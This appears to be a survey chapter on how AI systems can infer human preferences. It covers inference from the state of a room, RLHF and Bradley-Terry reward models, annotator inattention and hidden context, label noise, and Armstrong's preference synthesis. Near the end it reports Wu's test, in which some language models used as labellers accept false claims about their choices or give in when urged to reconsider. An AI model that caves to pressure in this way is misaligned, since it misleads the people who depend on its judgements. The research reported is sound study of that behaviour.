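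Asking people may work better than scanning them. In the snack-choice study that also collected overall ratings, about 80% of choices agreed with the ratings, although the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Smith and colleagues did not test whether scans add anything to what people can report, and they acknowledge that scans are expensive and inconvenient. They had more success predicting a group's average valuations, even when they included every participant. Those averages could help a shop decide what to stock but wouldn't tell a helper what Nadia wants.

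Even perfect predictions of a person's choices would not show which choices were mistakes. A brain scan of Nadia at the end of a night shift might correctly predict that she would take the cigarette, even if taking it were a mistake.

### What an unbroken vase shows

Suppose Nadia's colleague did give her a packet of cigarettes for her birthday, and a household robot finds it unopened on her kitchen table 30 days later. If she wanted to smoke, she might have a 10% chance of opening it each day. If she wanted to stay off cigarettes, the chance might be 1%. The packet would have a 4% chance of staying unopened for 30 days in the first case and a 74% chance in the second, so finding it unopened favours the second explanation by about 17 to 1. After a single day, the ratio would be only 1.1 to 1. If the packet had fallen behind the fridge on her birthday and she never saw it again, the fact that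 it was unopened would not be evidence of what she wanted.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot has never watched Alice, but it can see that the vase is intact after she has been walking around the room. It assumes that she acted according to a version of Boltzmann choice, and calculates how likely the present state *s* would be under each possible reward function *r*:

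*P*(*s* | *r*) = the sum of *P*(past | *r*) over all pasts that end in *s*

Most careless ways of crossing the room would break the vase. Since the vase is unbroken, the robot infers that Alice wanted to keep it intact, and adds this to the goal she gave it.

Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small simulated rooms. One had the robot follow only its instructions. Another had it avoid any change to the features of the room. The last had it avoid actions that would make other states of the world harder to reach.

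| Test | Instructions only | Avoids change | Keeps states reachable | Infers from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, which the instruction omits | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
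| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. Neither of the cautious methods can discover that Alice wants something done. The robot that inferred her wants from the room saw two apples in a basket that had once been empty, and picked more. It also made some harmless wrong inferences. In the battery test, for example, one battery was missing and the train was running, so the robot concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries.

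The last row has the same explanation as the packet behind the fridge. Alice had no reason to go near the distant vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it considered pasts in which she could have broken the vase, and so protected it. The robot behaved better with less information, but only because it happened to consider the right possibilities.

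The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little about what she wants. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates her interest in the apples, because someone who cared about them would have collected more than two in that time.

In all of these tests, the researchers gave the robot an exact model of its world and chose the features that the reward could depend on. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) removed some of this help by training a neural network to simulate backwards from the present state. The method performed fairly well on simulated robot tasks using only a few observed states, but the paper concludes that such evidence can't completely replace other information about the reward.

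People also benefit from conditions they did nothing to create, and Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Their method explains the present state by human action, so it would not infer that people want to breathe. The researchers think this limitation matters little for household robots but could become important for more capable machines.

### Treating evidence as a choice

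Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of evidence with a single formula. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, which she may never have listed or even thought of as options. The robot must decide what was in the set and what each option would mean for its own behaviour:

| What the person does | Options she could have chosen | What each option means |
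|---|---|---|
| Compares two of the robot's routes | The two routes | The route itself |
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | The route itself |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might have given | The routes that fit the words |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The pasts that lead to that state |

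The robot then applies Boltzmann choice, scoring each option by the average reward of the behaviour it stands for. Suppose the robot thinks carrying on is equally likely to be 2 points better or 2 points worse than stopping. With *β* = 1, its owner has a 12% chance of switching it off in the first case and an 88% chance in the second. If she switches it off, the robot should be 88% sure that carrying on was worse, and it can use what it learned to avoid similar mistakes later.

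A robot can also interpret an instruction by considering what the person could have said instead. Standing still would obey "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said so. The instruction is therefore better evidence that the person wants it to walk around the water. Similarly, switching a robot off is evidence that the owner thought a small correction would not be enough.

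If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is known, the robot can multiply their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues also let a simulated robot choose which kind of evidence to request. Demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later, for finer adjustments.

The main risk is that the robot assumes the wrong set of options. Suppose the colleague's company is worth 3 points to Nadia and a cigarette −1. Smoking with him scores 2, standing with him without smoking scores 3, and going home alone scores 0. If she thinks she must either smoke with him or go home, she will smoke 88% of the time at *β* = 1. If the robot assumes she was choosing between smoking and not smoking in his company, it will infer from this frequency that a cigarette is worth 2 points to her. That estimate has the wrong sign, even though the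 formula and the robot's value of *β* are correct.

The framework fits response times and brain scans less well, and Jeon and colleagues don't include either in their survey. Nadia doesn't hesitate for 3 seconds in order to get a better result, and she doesn't choose how her brain responds to a picture at all. Inferring her preferences from this evidence requires a model of how her mind works as well as a list of her options.

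### What people write about their decisions

The people who chose homes and reported their weights so accurately had a table of features in front of them. Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, used language models to make something like this table from ordinary writing, mostly requests for advice on Reddit. They also surveyed a sample of Americans, whose dilemmas involved much the same considerations.

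A language model picked out posts about a choice between two options, then described the options and listed the benefits and drawbacks of each. Another program compared every benefit and drawback with sentences representing 207 considerations from earlier research, such as "increases wealth" and "fosters a sense of belonging". If Nadia had posted about the hospital job, the programs might have identified a gain in money and a possible loss of closeness to her partner. Many of the real dilemmas involved a similar trade-off between relationships and money or work.

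In a sample of the language model's work, participants judged 95.5% of its descriptions of options and 90.3% of its reasons accurate. The researchers then gave dilemmas to other participants and predicted their choices. A standard model of decision-making that used the extracted reasons predicted these choices better than models based on the unprocessed text, demographics or personality.

This is good evidence that written reasons help to predict choices, but the participants were responding to written dilemmas and didn't have to live with the results. Smith and colleagues note that answers to hypothetical questions are biased towards options that people see as more virtuous. A model can also do well on such a test by learning which option most people would take, but a helper needs to know where Nadia differs from most people.

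To learn that, a helper could read her diary, messages and other records. But a personal archive may also contain other people's opinions of her and AI-written summaries. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, tested what happens when these summaries are wrong. They gave a small language model 32 invented cases and asked it a yes-or-no question about each case twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. With every record labelled by source, the model answered 45 of the 64 questions correctly. When the researchers added five copies of a summary that contradicted the original record, it answered 32 correctly, which is no better than guessing. Removing the summaries before the model read the archive brought the score back to 45.

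The test shows that repeating a false summary can do damage even when its source is clearly labelled. It doesn't show how often this happens with better models. The model in the test was unreliable from the start, changing its answer in 19 of the 32 cases when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

### What no archive can settle

Even an accurate archive may not show what a person would prefer. Suppose Nadia has kept a diary for twenty years but has never had to decide whether to leave her home town. She could have written exactly the same diary whether she would rather take a hospital job in the city or stay.

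Alpay and Alpay prove that any method based only on the archive must be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds. The evidence is the same in both, so the method must give each answer with the same probability in both. If it recommends the city 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time in the first world and 30% in the second. The two success rates can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one is 50% or lower. Another twenty years of diary entries would not help if they would be the same in both worlds. The argument also applies to two different people who would have left the same archive.

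This limits accuracy in the worst case, not on average. If 95% of people with the same archive as Nadia would rather stay, a machine that always recommends staying will be right for 95% of them. It will be wrong for the other 5%, and it can't identify them from the archive.

Alpay and Alpay point out that new evidence, such as an experiment or a direct and reliable statement of what the person prefers, can distinguish the two worlds. Calling a statement reliable is a normative assumption. Under that assumption, a helper could learn more about the job from a single honest answer by Nadia than from her whole diary.

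Until she answers, Alpay and Alpay would have the machine report that the question is unresolved. They distinguish this from advising her to postpone the decision, because postponing is itself an option she may or may not want. If the hospital needs a reply by Friday, for example, advising her to wait is in effect advising her to stay.

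## Learning from human comparisons of AI outputs

A company training a chatbot can't ask people about every answer the chatbot might give, so it collects many small judgements from many people and trains a model to generalise from them. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the main way AI developers use human preferences in training.

### From two answers to a score

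The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The chatbot produces two answers to the same prompt, such as "How can I stop smoking?"
2. A person, called an annotator, picks the better answer. This choice is the label.
3. The developers train a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a score, to predict the labels.
4. They train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

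The third step normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is Boltzmann choice between two options, with *β* set to 1. The predicted probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 1, the model predicts that 73% of labels will favour the higher-scoring answer. For each label, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scored the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scored it 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to minimise the total penalty.

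With enough labels, this procedure estimates the score gaps between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt wouldn't change any predictions, so we can't tell from the labels whether a good answer about smoking is worth more than a good answer about tax. The network also has to extrapolate to answers that annotators didn't compare. The estimates reflect what those particular annotators chose with the instructions and time they had. An annotator who compares two paragraphs about nicotine patches is judging the text, not how reading it might affect someone's life.

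Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. It assumes the same relationship between scores and choices, so it has the same limits.

### When annotators miss the difference

If annotators split evenly between two answers, the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores. But one answer might be much better in a way few annotators notice, perhaps because it avoids a subtle medical error. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies how such cases affect the scores.

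Xing's model comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people decide how much effort to spend on gathering information before they choose. It uses log odds, the logarithm of the number of labels for one answer divided by the number for the other. For a given pair of answers, the log odds are

*ℓ* = *η* + *β*Δ

Here Δ is how much better the first answer would seem to someone who had considered everything relevant. The multiplier *β* is how much attention annotators give that difference, and *η* is a default tendency to choose one of the answers regardless of Δ, for instance because of its format or position. Ordinary Boltzmann choice uses the same *β* for every pair, but Xing's model lets it vary because some differences are easier to see than others. If Δ is 0.1 and *β* is 1, 52.5% of annotators choose the better answer, the same share as when Δ is 5 and *β* is 0.02.

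Unequal attention can put the answers in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose *A* is the best of three answers about smoking, but it is long and few annotators read it carefully. *B* and *C* are short, and next to *B* the mistake in *C* is obvious. Xing's three-item example, with the small quantity *ε* in it set to 0.4, gives these figures:

| Comparison | True gap | Attention (*β*) | Annotators who choose the better answer | What the fitted scores predict |
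|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* with *B* | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| *A* with *C* | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| *B* with *C* | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for *A*, 1.11 for *B* and 0 for *C*. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to give answer *B*, although most annotators prefer *A* to it. This happens because the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their overall win rate. *A* wins 60% of its comparisons, while *B* wins 40% against *A* and 88% against *C*, an average of 64%.

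The ranking also depends on which pairs the developers choose to show. If annotators compared *A* with *B* four times as often as each of the other pairs, *A* would rank first with the same percentages.

Xing proves that scores can match the log odds exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Here, going from *A* to *B* to *C* and back to *A* gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no set of scores fits exactly. If attention were equal for every pair and there were no defaults, the sum would always be zero. But scores can fit exactly and still be wrong. For example, if annotators consistently favour a familiar format, the scores can include points for the format.

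A different way of fitting the scores can't solve the problem in general, because the labels don't separate reward, attention and defaults. Without defaults, the log odds of 0.4 between *A* and *B* give only the gap multiplied by *β*, as Nadia's trips to work did. With defaults, they could come from a gap of −1, which would make *B* the better answer, if *β* is 0.4 and a default adds 0.8 in favour of *A*. Xing proves that any set of rewards, with any amounts of attention, can explain any labels if the defaults are free to vary. If there are no defaults, the majority shows which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much.

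Low attention also makes labels much less informative. To identify the better of two answers with at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least about 20 labels when *βΔ* is 0.4 and about 2,000 when it is 0.04. Reducing attention to a tenth therefore raises the minimum number of labels a hundredfold.

Xing looked for signs of loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. After excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the pattern in the log odds. If a single score per model were correct, chance would produce about 2.5% on average, and would produce 4.2% or more in fewer than 1% of cases.

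This is good evidence that a single score per model doesn't fit these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. It was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model. Unequal attention is one possible cause, but the votes also combine many prompts and many people, and, as Xing acknowledges, combining groups with different preferences can produce loops too.

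### When annotators differ in ways the labels omit

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study this kind of mixture in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the annotator's identity, her mood, or the instructions she was following. If Nadia labelled answers about smoking at the end of a night shift and again on her day off, the time of day could be hidden context.

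The main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families, find the information slightly annoying, and lose 1 point each from seeing it. The other 20% gain 20 points each. The average gain from showing the information is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points, but 80% of the labels are against showing it. The reward model therefore learns to score responses higher when they leave it out.

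Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average chance of winning against the others. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. That is why *B* came out ahead of *A* in Xing's example. The rule gives less weight to strong preferences than an average of utilities would, which hurts the low-income students but stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the result.

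No other method can reliably recover the average utility from comparisons alone. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the labels would be the same, but the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 points. The developers need evidence of how much the information matters to each group. They also need a common scale for different people's gains, and the lack of one made it hard to decide whether Nadia or Omar should get the parking space.

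Voting rules can also reward dishonesty. Suppose an annotator likes *A* best, then *B*, then *C*, and suspects that *B* is *A*'s closest rival. She can lower *B*'s average by falsely labelling *C* as better than *B*.

Hidden context is often harmless. If it adds random variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, the scores generally rank the answers by average utility. Annotators' tiredness or slight carelessness might add this kind of variation. Income in the Pell Grant example doesn't, because it affects the value of one answer much more than the other.

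Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. The labels didn't show which instruction an annotator had followed, so the instruction was hidden context. In one version of the method, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores when the researchers trained the model only on helpfulness labels, 77% when they used only harmlessness labels, and 53% when they used both. The method had therefore detected the conflict between the two kinds of labels.

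The researchers also tested whether the range could help against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one:

| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
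| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the low end of its range nearly halved the standard model's rate of preferring harmful answers but lowered accuracy on ordinary prompts by 2 points. Estimating a range didn't help by itself, since judging by the average did worse than the standard model. The test measured only the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them. This kind of caution also wouldn't help the low-income students, because a cautious model would avoid an answer that most users dislike.

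Other researchers try to learn how preferences differ between people. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden variable for each user and makes the scores depend on it, so a student who needs financial aid could get different answers from one who doesn't. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) instead treats each group's preferences as a separate goal and looks for model behaviours that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. These behaviours favour different groups, so somebody still has to choose among them.

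### When there may be no preference to record

All these methods assume that the annotators have preferences. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that researchers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine the labels. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their earlier answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

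Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response, and looked for them in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart, and sorted them as follows:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example of one person's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
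| Constructed preference | A judgement based on whatever stood out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A problem with the task or how the person did it | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not be fully settled | Agreement that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

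These numbers don't show how common each kind is among all ratings, because the researchers selected cases where people were inconsistent. The categories also depend on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about. Their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition.

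Estimates of how often people are inconsistent vary widely. In 20% of 683 pairs of very similar items in PRISM, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. In a check that used a much larger pool of pairs, the figure was 55%.

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other.

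They also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and took a majority vote. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them.

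Even 11% would be a lot in a typical set of prompts, but Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline ones. They aimed for 64% to fall in the middle of their harmfulness range, where a small change in the ratings can easily reverse a majority.

Careful judgment can also raise the measure of inconsistency, which compares how much a person's ratings vary within a topic with how much they would vary in a random selection of her ratings. Suppose two prompts are about poisons, one from a parent who wants to store cleaning products safely and one from somebody planning a murder. An annotator who rates them 10 and 90 looks less consistent than one who rates both at 90, even though she may have thought harder about each request.

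The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be more permissive. The difference could also arise if some people treat every prompt on a sensitive topic as harmful. They would get low inconsistency scores and high average ratings, whether or not their preferences were more genuine.

Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same data as a sign that people's values differ. For example, they found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings. But personal characteristics explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% including combinations of characteristics, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

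Adapting a model to each person significantly improved its predictions of that person's ratings, which is better evidence that the ratings are meaningful. Adapting the model wouldn't help if people were answering at random. Some of the improvement could still come from habits that reveal little about anyone's values, such as using only the top half of the scale.

### How much bad labels matter

If some labels record no preference, the reward model might still learn from the rest. Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment with chatbot answers, also tested how much wrong labels harm a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a set of about 160,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of two sizes on it.

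When 16% of the labels were wrong, the average gap between the smaller model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers halved. The larger model's gap halved when 33% were wrong. But accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the chosen answer higher, hardly changed at first. The smaller model's accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point with 10% of the labels reversed, and was still above 61% with 30% reversed.

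Arithmetic explains much of this difference. Suppose 80% of annotators choose *A* over *B*. If 30% of the labels are then reversed at random, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the labels still favor *A*. The score gap that fits the labels shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but *A* still scores higher, and accuracy measures only which answer scores higher.

Smaller gaps do no harm if they all shrink in the same proportion, because the best answer still has the highest score, but here the order changed too. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked the answers differently from the one trained on the original labels in about 20% of test comparisons. The correlation between its scores and answer length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

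Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and measured the quality of the chosen answers with a model trained on the original labels. As the share of reversed labels rose, the chosen answers beat a random pick by a smaller margin, and at 50% they were no better than a random pick. But the model trained with half its labels reversed still gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

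It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest in score nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% where they were furthest apart left most of it intact. Wu finds this especially worrying because people are probably least reliable when two answers are close. But Wu reversed every label in the group, which systematically teaches the model the wrong answer, whereas uncertain annotators would choose more or less at random, so about half of their labels would still match the original ones.

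### The case for comparisons, and ways to improve them

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons work reasonably well when annotators understand the criterion the same way, have stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort their choices, and they don't propose abandoning RLHF. Many comparisons probably meet these conditions, especially when one answer is clearly better. Comparing two concrete answers is often easier than giving an opinion on an abstract political question, so Converse's results may not carry over.

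A defender can add that a preference doesn't have to be perfectly stable to be useful. If someone chooses *A* over *B* in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable, but they object that the same labels could come from someone who has no preference and responds to the wording or the order of the answers.

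The simplest way to check whether annotators are consistent is to show them some of the same items again. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a project spends $5,000 on 10,000 labels, and repeating 5% of them costs another $250. The repeats would identify people who answer at random. The researchers say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving their labels less weight, produces a better reward model.

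Xing recommends recording how long annotators take, which could help distinguish a close call from a difference that is hard to see. In the supporting experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The researchers knew how much closer one bar was than the other, so they could compare this gap with people's responses. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response time gave some information about the size of the gap, while a single choice gave almost none.

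People might behave differently when they compare chatbot answers. An annotator could decide quickly because one answer is much better, or because she has read only the first line of each. Xing argues that the most useful improvements would help people notice what matters, since collecting more labels from inattentive annotators achieves little. For example, a tool could point out that two answers about smoking recommend different doses of nicotine, but Xing doesn't test any such tools.

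Developers could also replace human annotators with language models. Wu tested 15 models by asking each to choose between two answers and then calmly telling it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. In a separate test, Wu disagreed with each model's choice and urged it to reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested correctly, the median model gave in 91% of the time. These results suggest that models' choices are not much more settled than people's, though they don't show that the first choices are wrong, since nobody normally argues with a model while it labels data.

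None of the consistency checks would detect annotators who reliably judge different things. When asked which answer about smoking is more helpful, one annotator might always choose the more informative answer and another the more encouraging one. Both would give the same answer whenever a question was repeated, and the reward model would combine their labels as if they had judged the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the instructions, and rewriting the instructions if annotators interpreted them differently.

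## Building a complete ordering from partial evidence

Clearer instructions make annotators' judgements easier to combine, but nobody can ask enough questions to cover everything one person wants. A machine with years of data on Nadia would have a record of only some of her preferences, and some of those would conflict. Somebody has to choose how to fill the gaps and settle the conflicts to get a complete ordering. The machine could combine her current preferences by a fixed procedure, or try to estimate what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer.

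Armstrong's 2019 procedure combines a person's current preferences into a single utility function for that person at roughly one point in time. According to the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combination. Armstrong doesn't claim that people already have such a function. He wants one because it tends to stay stable when an agent can modify itself, and because designers can move it easily from one agent to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree with this aim because they think alignment researchers should stop treating expected utility maximisation as the standard of rational agency.

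### Finding preferences in mental models

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning what a person wants from behaviour alone, so Armstrong looks at how people think. When Nadia thinks "I wish I were rich", she imagines two situations that differ in one respect, being rich and being poor, and judges being rich better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. Another example is not wanting to go down an alley for fear of muggers.

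He also gives a formal definition. A mental model contains variables, such as which of someone's friends are sleeping together and which of them know about it. A piece of gossip gives values to some of these variables and leaves the rest open, so it describes a set of situations. For two such sets *S* and *T*, the person's judgement *J*(*S*, *T*) is a number, positive if she prefers *S* and negative if she prefers *T*. Its size, or weight, is the strength of the preference. Reversing the order reverses the sign, so *J*(*T*, *S*) = −*J*(*S*, *T*). For most pairs *J* has no value, because she isn't comparing them.

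One reader objected that someone might prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, which seems to break the rule about signs. The rule still holds if the description of each situation includes the day, or what the person has already eaten. But the reader still worried that if a condition is so easy to overlook in a choice of fruit, designers could overlook others that matter more.

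Armstrong acknowledges that treating these judgements as Nadia's preferences is a normative assumption. Under this assumption, two people who would behave identically in every situation could have different preferences if different mental models produced their behaviour.

### Asking without changing the answer

At any moment, Nadia is using only one or two mental models. To find out about the rest, Armstrong imagines what would happen if something briefly brought them to mind, such as a friend's question, an email or an item on television. He calls these prompts one-step hypotheticals. One example is "Imagine that you and your family are in space". A long story that might sway her opinion wouldn't count. She wouldn't have to reply, because only the judgement she would make in her head matters.

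Each prompt has to be the first one Nadia hears in a short period, such as a week, as if a separate copy of her heard each question, so that no answer can influence the next. Nobody could do this with a real person, so the AI would have to estimate her reactions from other evidence, including what psychologists know about how people think.

Another reader asked whether such questions reveal preferences or force people to invent them. Someone who had never considered whether a surviving tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights might answer at random and later find reasons for the answer. Armstrong thought such questions would do both. He expected unusual questions to produce more contradictions than ordinary ones, but thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative. People don't rationalise their answers afterwards, because nobody actually asks them the questions.

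He would give less weight to judgements about extreme situations, such as heaven or a world where plants are conscious, because people's concepts may no longer fit those situations. This caution comes from the designers, while Nadia might feel completely certain about what she would want in heaven.

The weights are probably harder to find than the direction of each preference. One reader of Armstrong's later work pointed out that people have trouble using a consistent scale for things of very different importance, and don't realize it. If Nadia rated her daughter's safety at 10 and a good cup of tea at 5, a machine that took the numbers literally would trade her daughter's safety for a little more than two cups.

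### From thoughts to the world

To use Nadia's judgement about being rich, a machine must identify what in her brain stands for "rich" and what that refers to in the world. Armstrong would approach this by prediction. If a pattern of activity in her brain predicts well how much money a person has, the machine can treat that pattern as being about money. But a complicated enough combination of brain signals can be made to match almost anything, so designers would have to limit which combinations count.

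The connotations of a concept can also help a machine interpret a preference when circumstances change. Someone who wants "natural" products often assumes that they are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. If the word no longer applied clearly, the machine could look for products with those qualities. That might completely satisfy one person but not another, who really objected to a particular manufacturing technique.

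The machine next has to group similar partial preferences and extend each group to all possible worlds. For example, it might extend Nadia's fear of muggers to a dislike of pain, violence and theft wherever they occur. It would then rank every world in that respect, and use other groups of preferences to rank the worlds in other respects.

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* shows that partial preferences can be completed in several ways. A robot that wants red cubes in one bin and blue eggs in another encounters a purple cube. It could ignore the cube, treat it as a red cube that counts for less, or put it in a spare bin for things in between. These three extensions agree about every object the robot has seen before. Which one it adopts depends on how its learning method generalises, on its designers' default choices, or on its own views about how it should extend its goals.

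A harder example came from a reader who valued positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. The reader thought that people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that machine learning couldn't do it for them. Armstrong agreed that current techniques were not good enough, but thought the problem arose in the earlier step of connecting concepts to the world. In either case, the final ordering has to rank worlds full of insects or simulated people, and for someone who cares about consciousness, that requires knowing whether those beings are conscious.

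*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* makes the related criticism that a machine would already need a very trustworthy understanding of how people think before it could translate a person's concepts into its own. Much of the difficulty of learning preferences would then lie in these early steps, before there are any preferences to combine.

### Weighing, adding and second thoughts

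Armstrong combines conflicting preferences by putting them on a common scale, multiplying each by its weight and adding the results. Suppose Nadia has a free evening. Her ambition, with a weight of 3, favours spending it at work on a project that might earn her a promotion. Friendship, with a weight of 2, favours an evening with friends. The scores for how well each plan serves each preference are invented:

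| Plan | Ambition | Friendship | Total with weights 3 and 2 | Total with weights 1.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work all evening | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| See friends all evening | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With her original weights, she should work. But suppose she also wishes that she cared less about status. This is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how to weigh them, and in Armstrong's procedure it changes the weights of the preferences below it. If it cuts the weight of her ambition by more than a third, seeing her friends becomes the better plan. A vague wish that took off only a tenth would leave ambition at 2.7, and she should still work. Meta-preferences therefore don't automatically override the preferences they are about.

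Armstrong expects good compromises to emerge from the addition. If Nadia could work until eight and still join her friends for dinner, serving ambition at 0.6 and friendship at 0.7, the total would be 3.2 with the original weights and 2.3 with the new ones. That beats both other plans in either case. A plan that served each preference only half as well as possible would total 2.5 or 1.75 and never come first. (The method works for Nadia's evening because the two preferences are easy to compare. Someone whose values have no common unit would have gaps in her ordering that the addition covers up.)

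Preferences about the procedure itself also count. In the toy model, the robot's answers vary with the wording of the question, and it can prefer to give less weight to the judgements that vary most. Armstrong arranges meta-preferences in levels so that each acts only on those below it. This avoids most loops, but some preferences don't fit into the levels. For example, "Simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself a simple meta-preference, so it applies to itself. Armstrong leaves cases like this unsolved.

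The procedure corrects factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a person only because she thinks it would make her happy and respected, the machine records that she wants happiness and respect, and would steer her away from the relationship if it would bring neither. But it doesn't correct her character, and Armstrong accepts that a bigoted or selfish person's utility function will be bigoted or selfish unless she has strong meta-preferences against being so.

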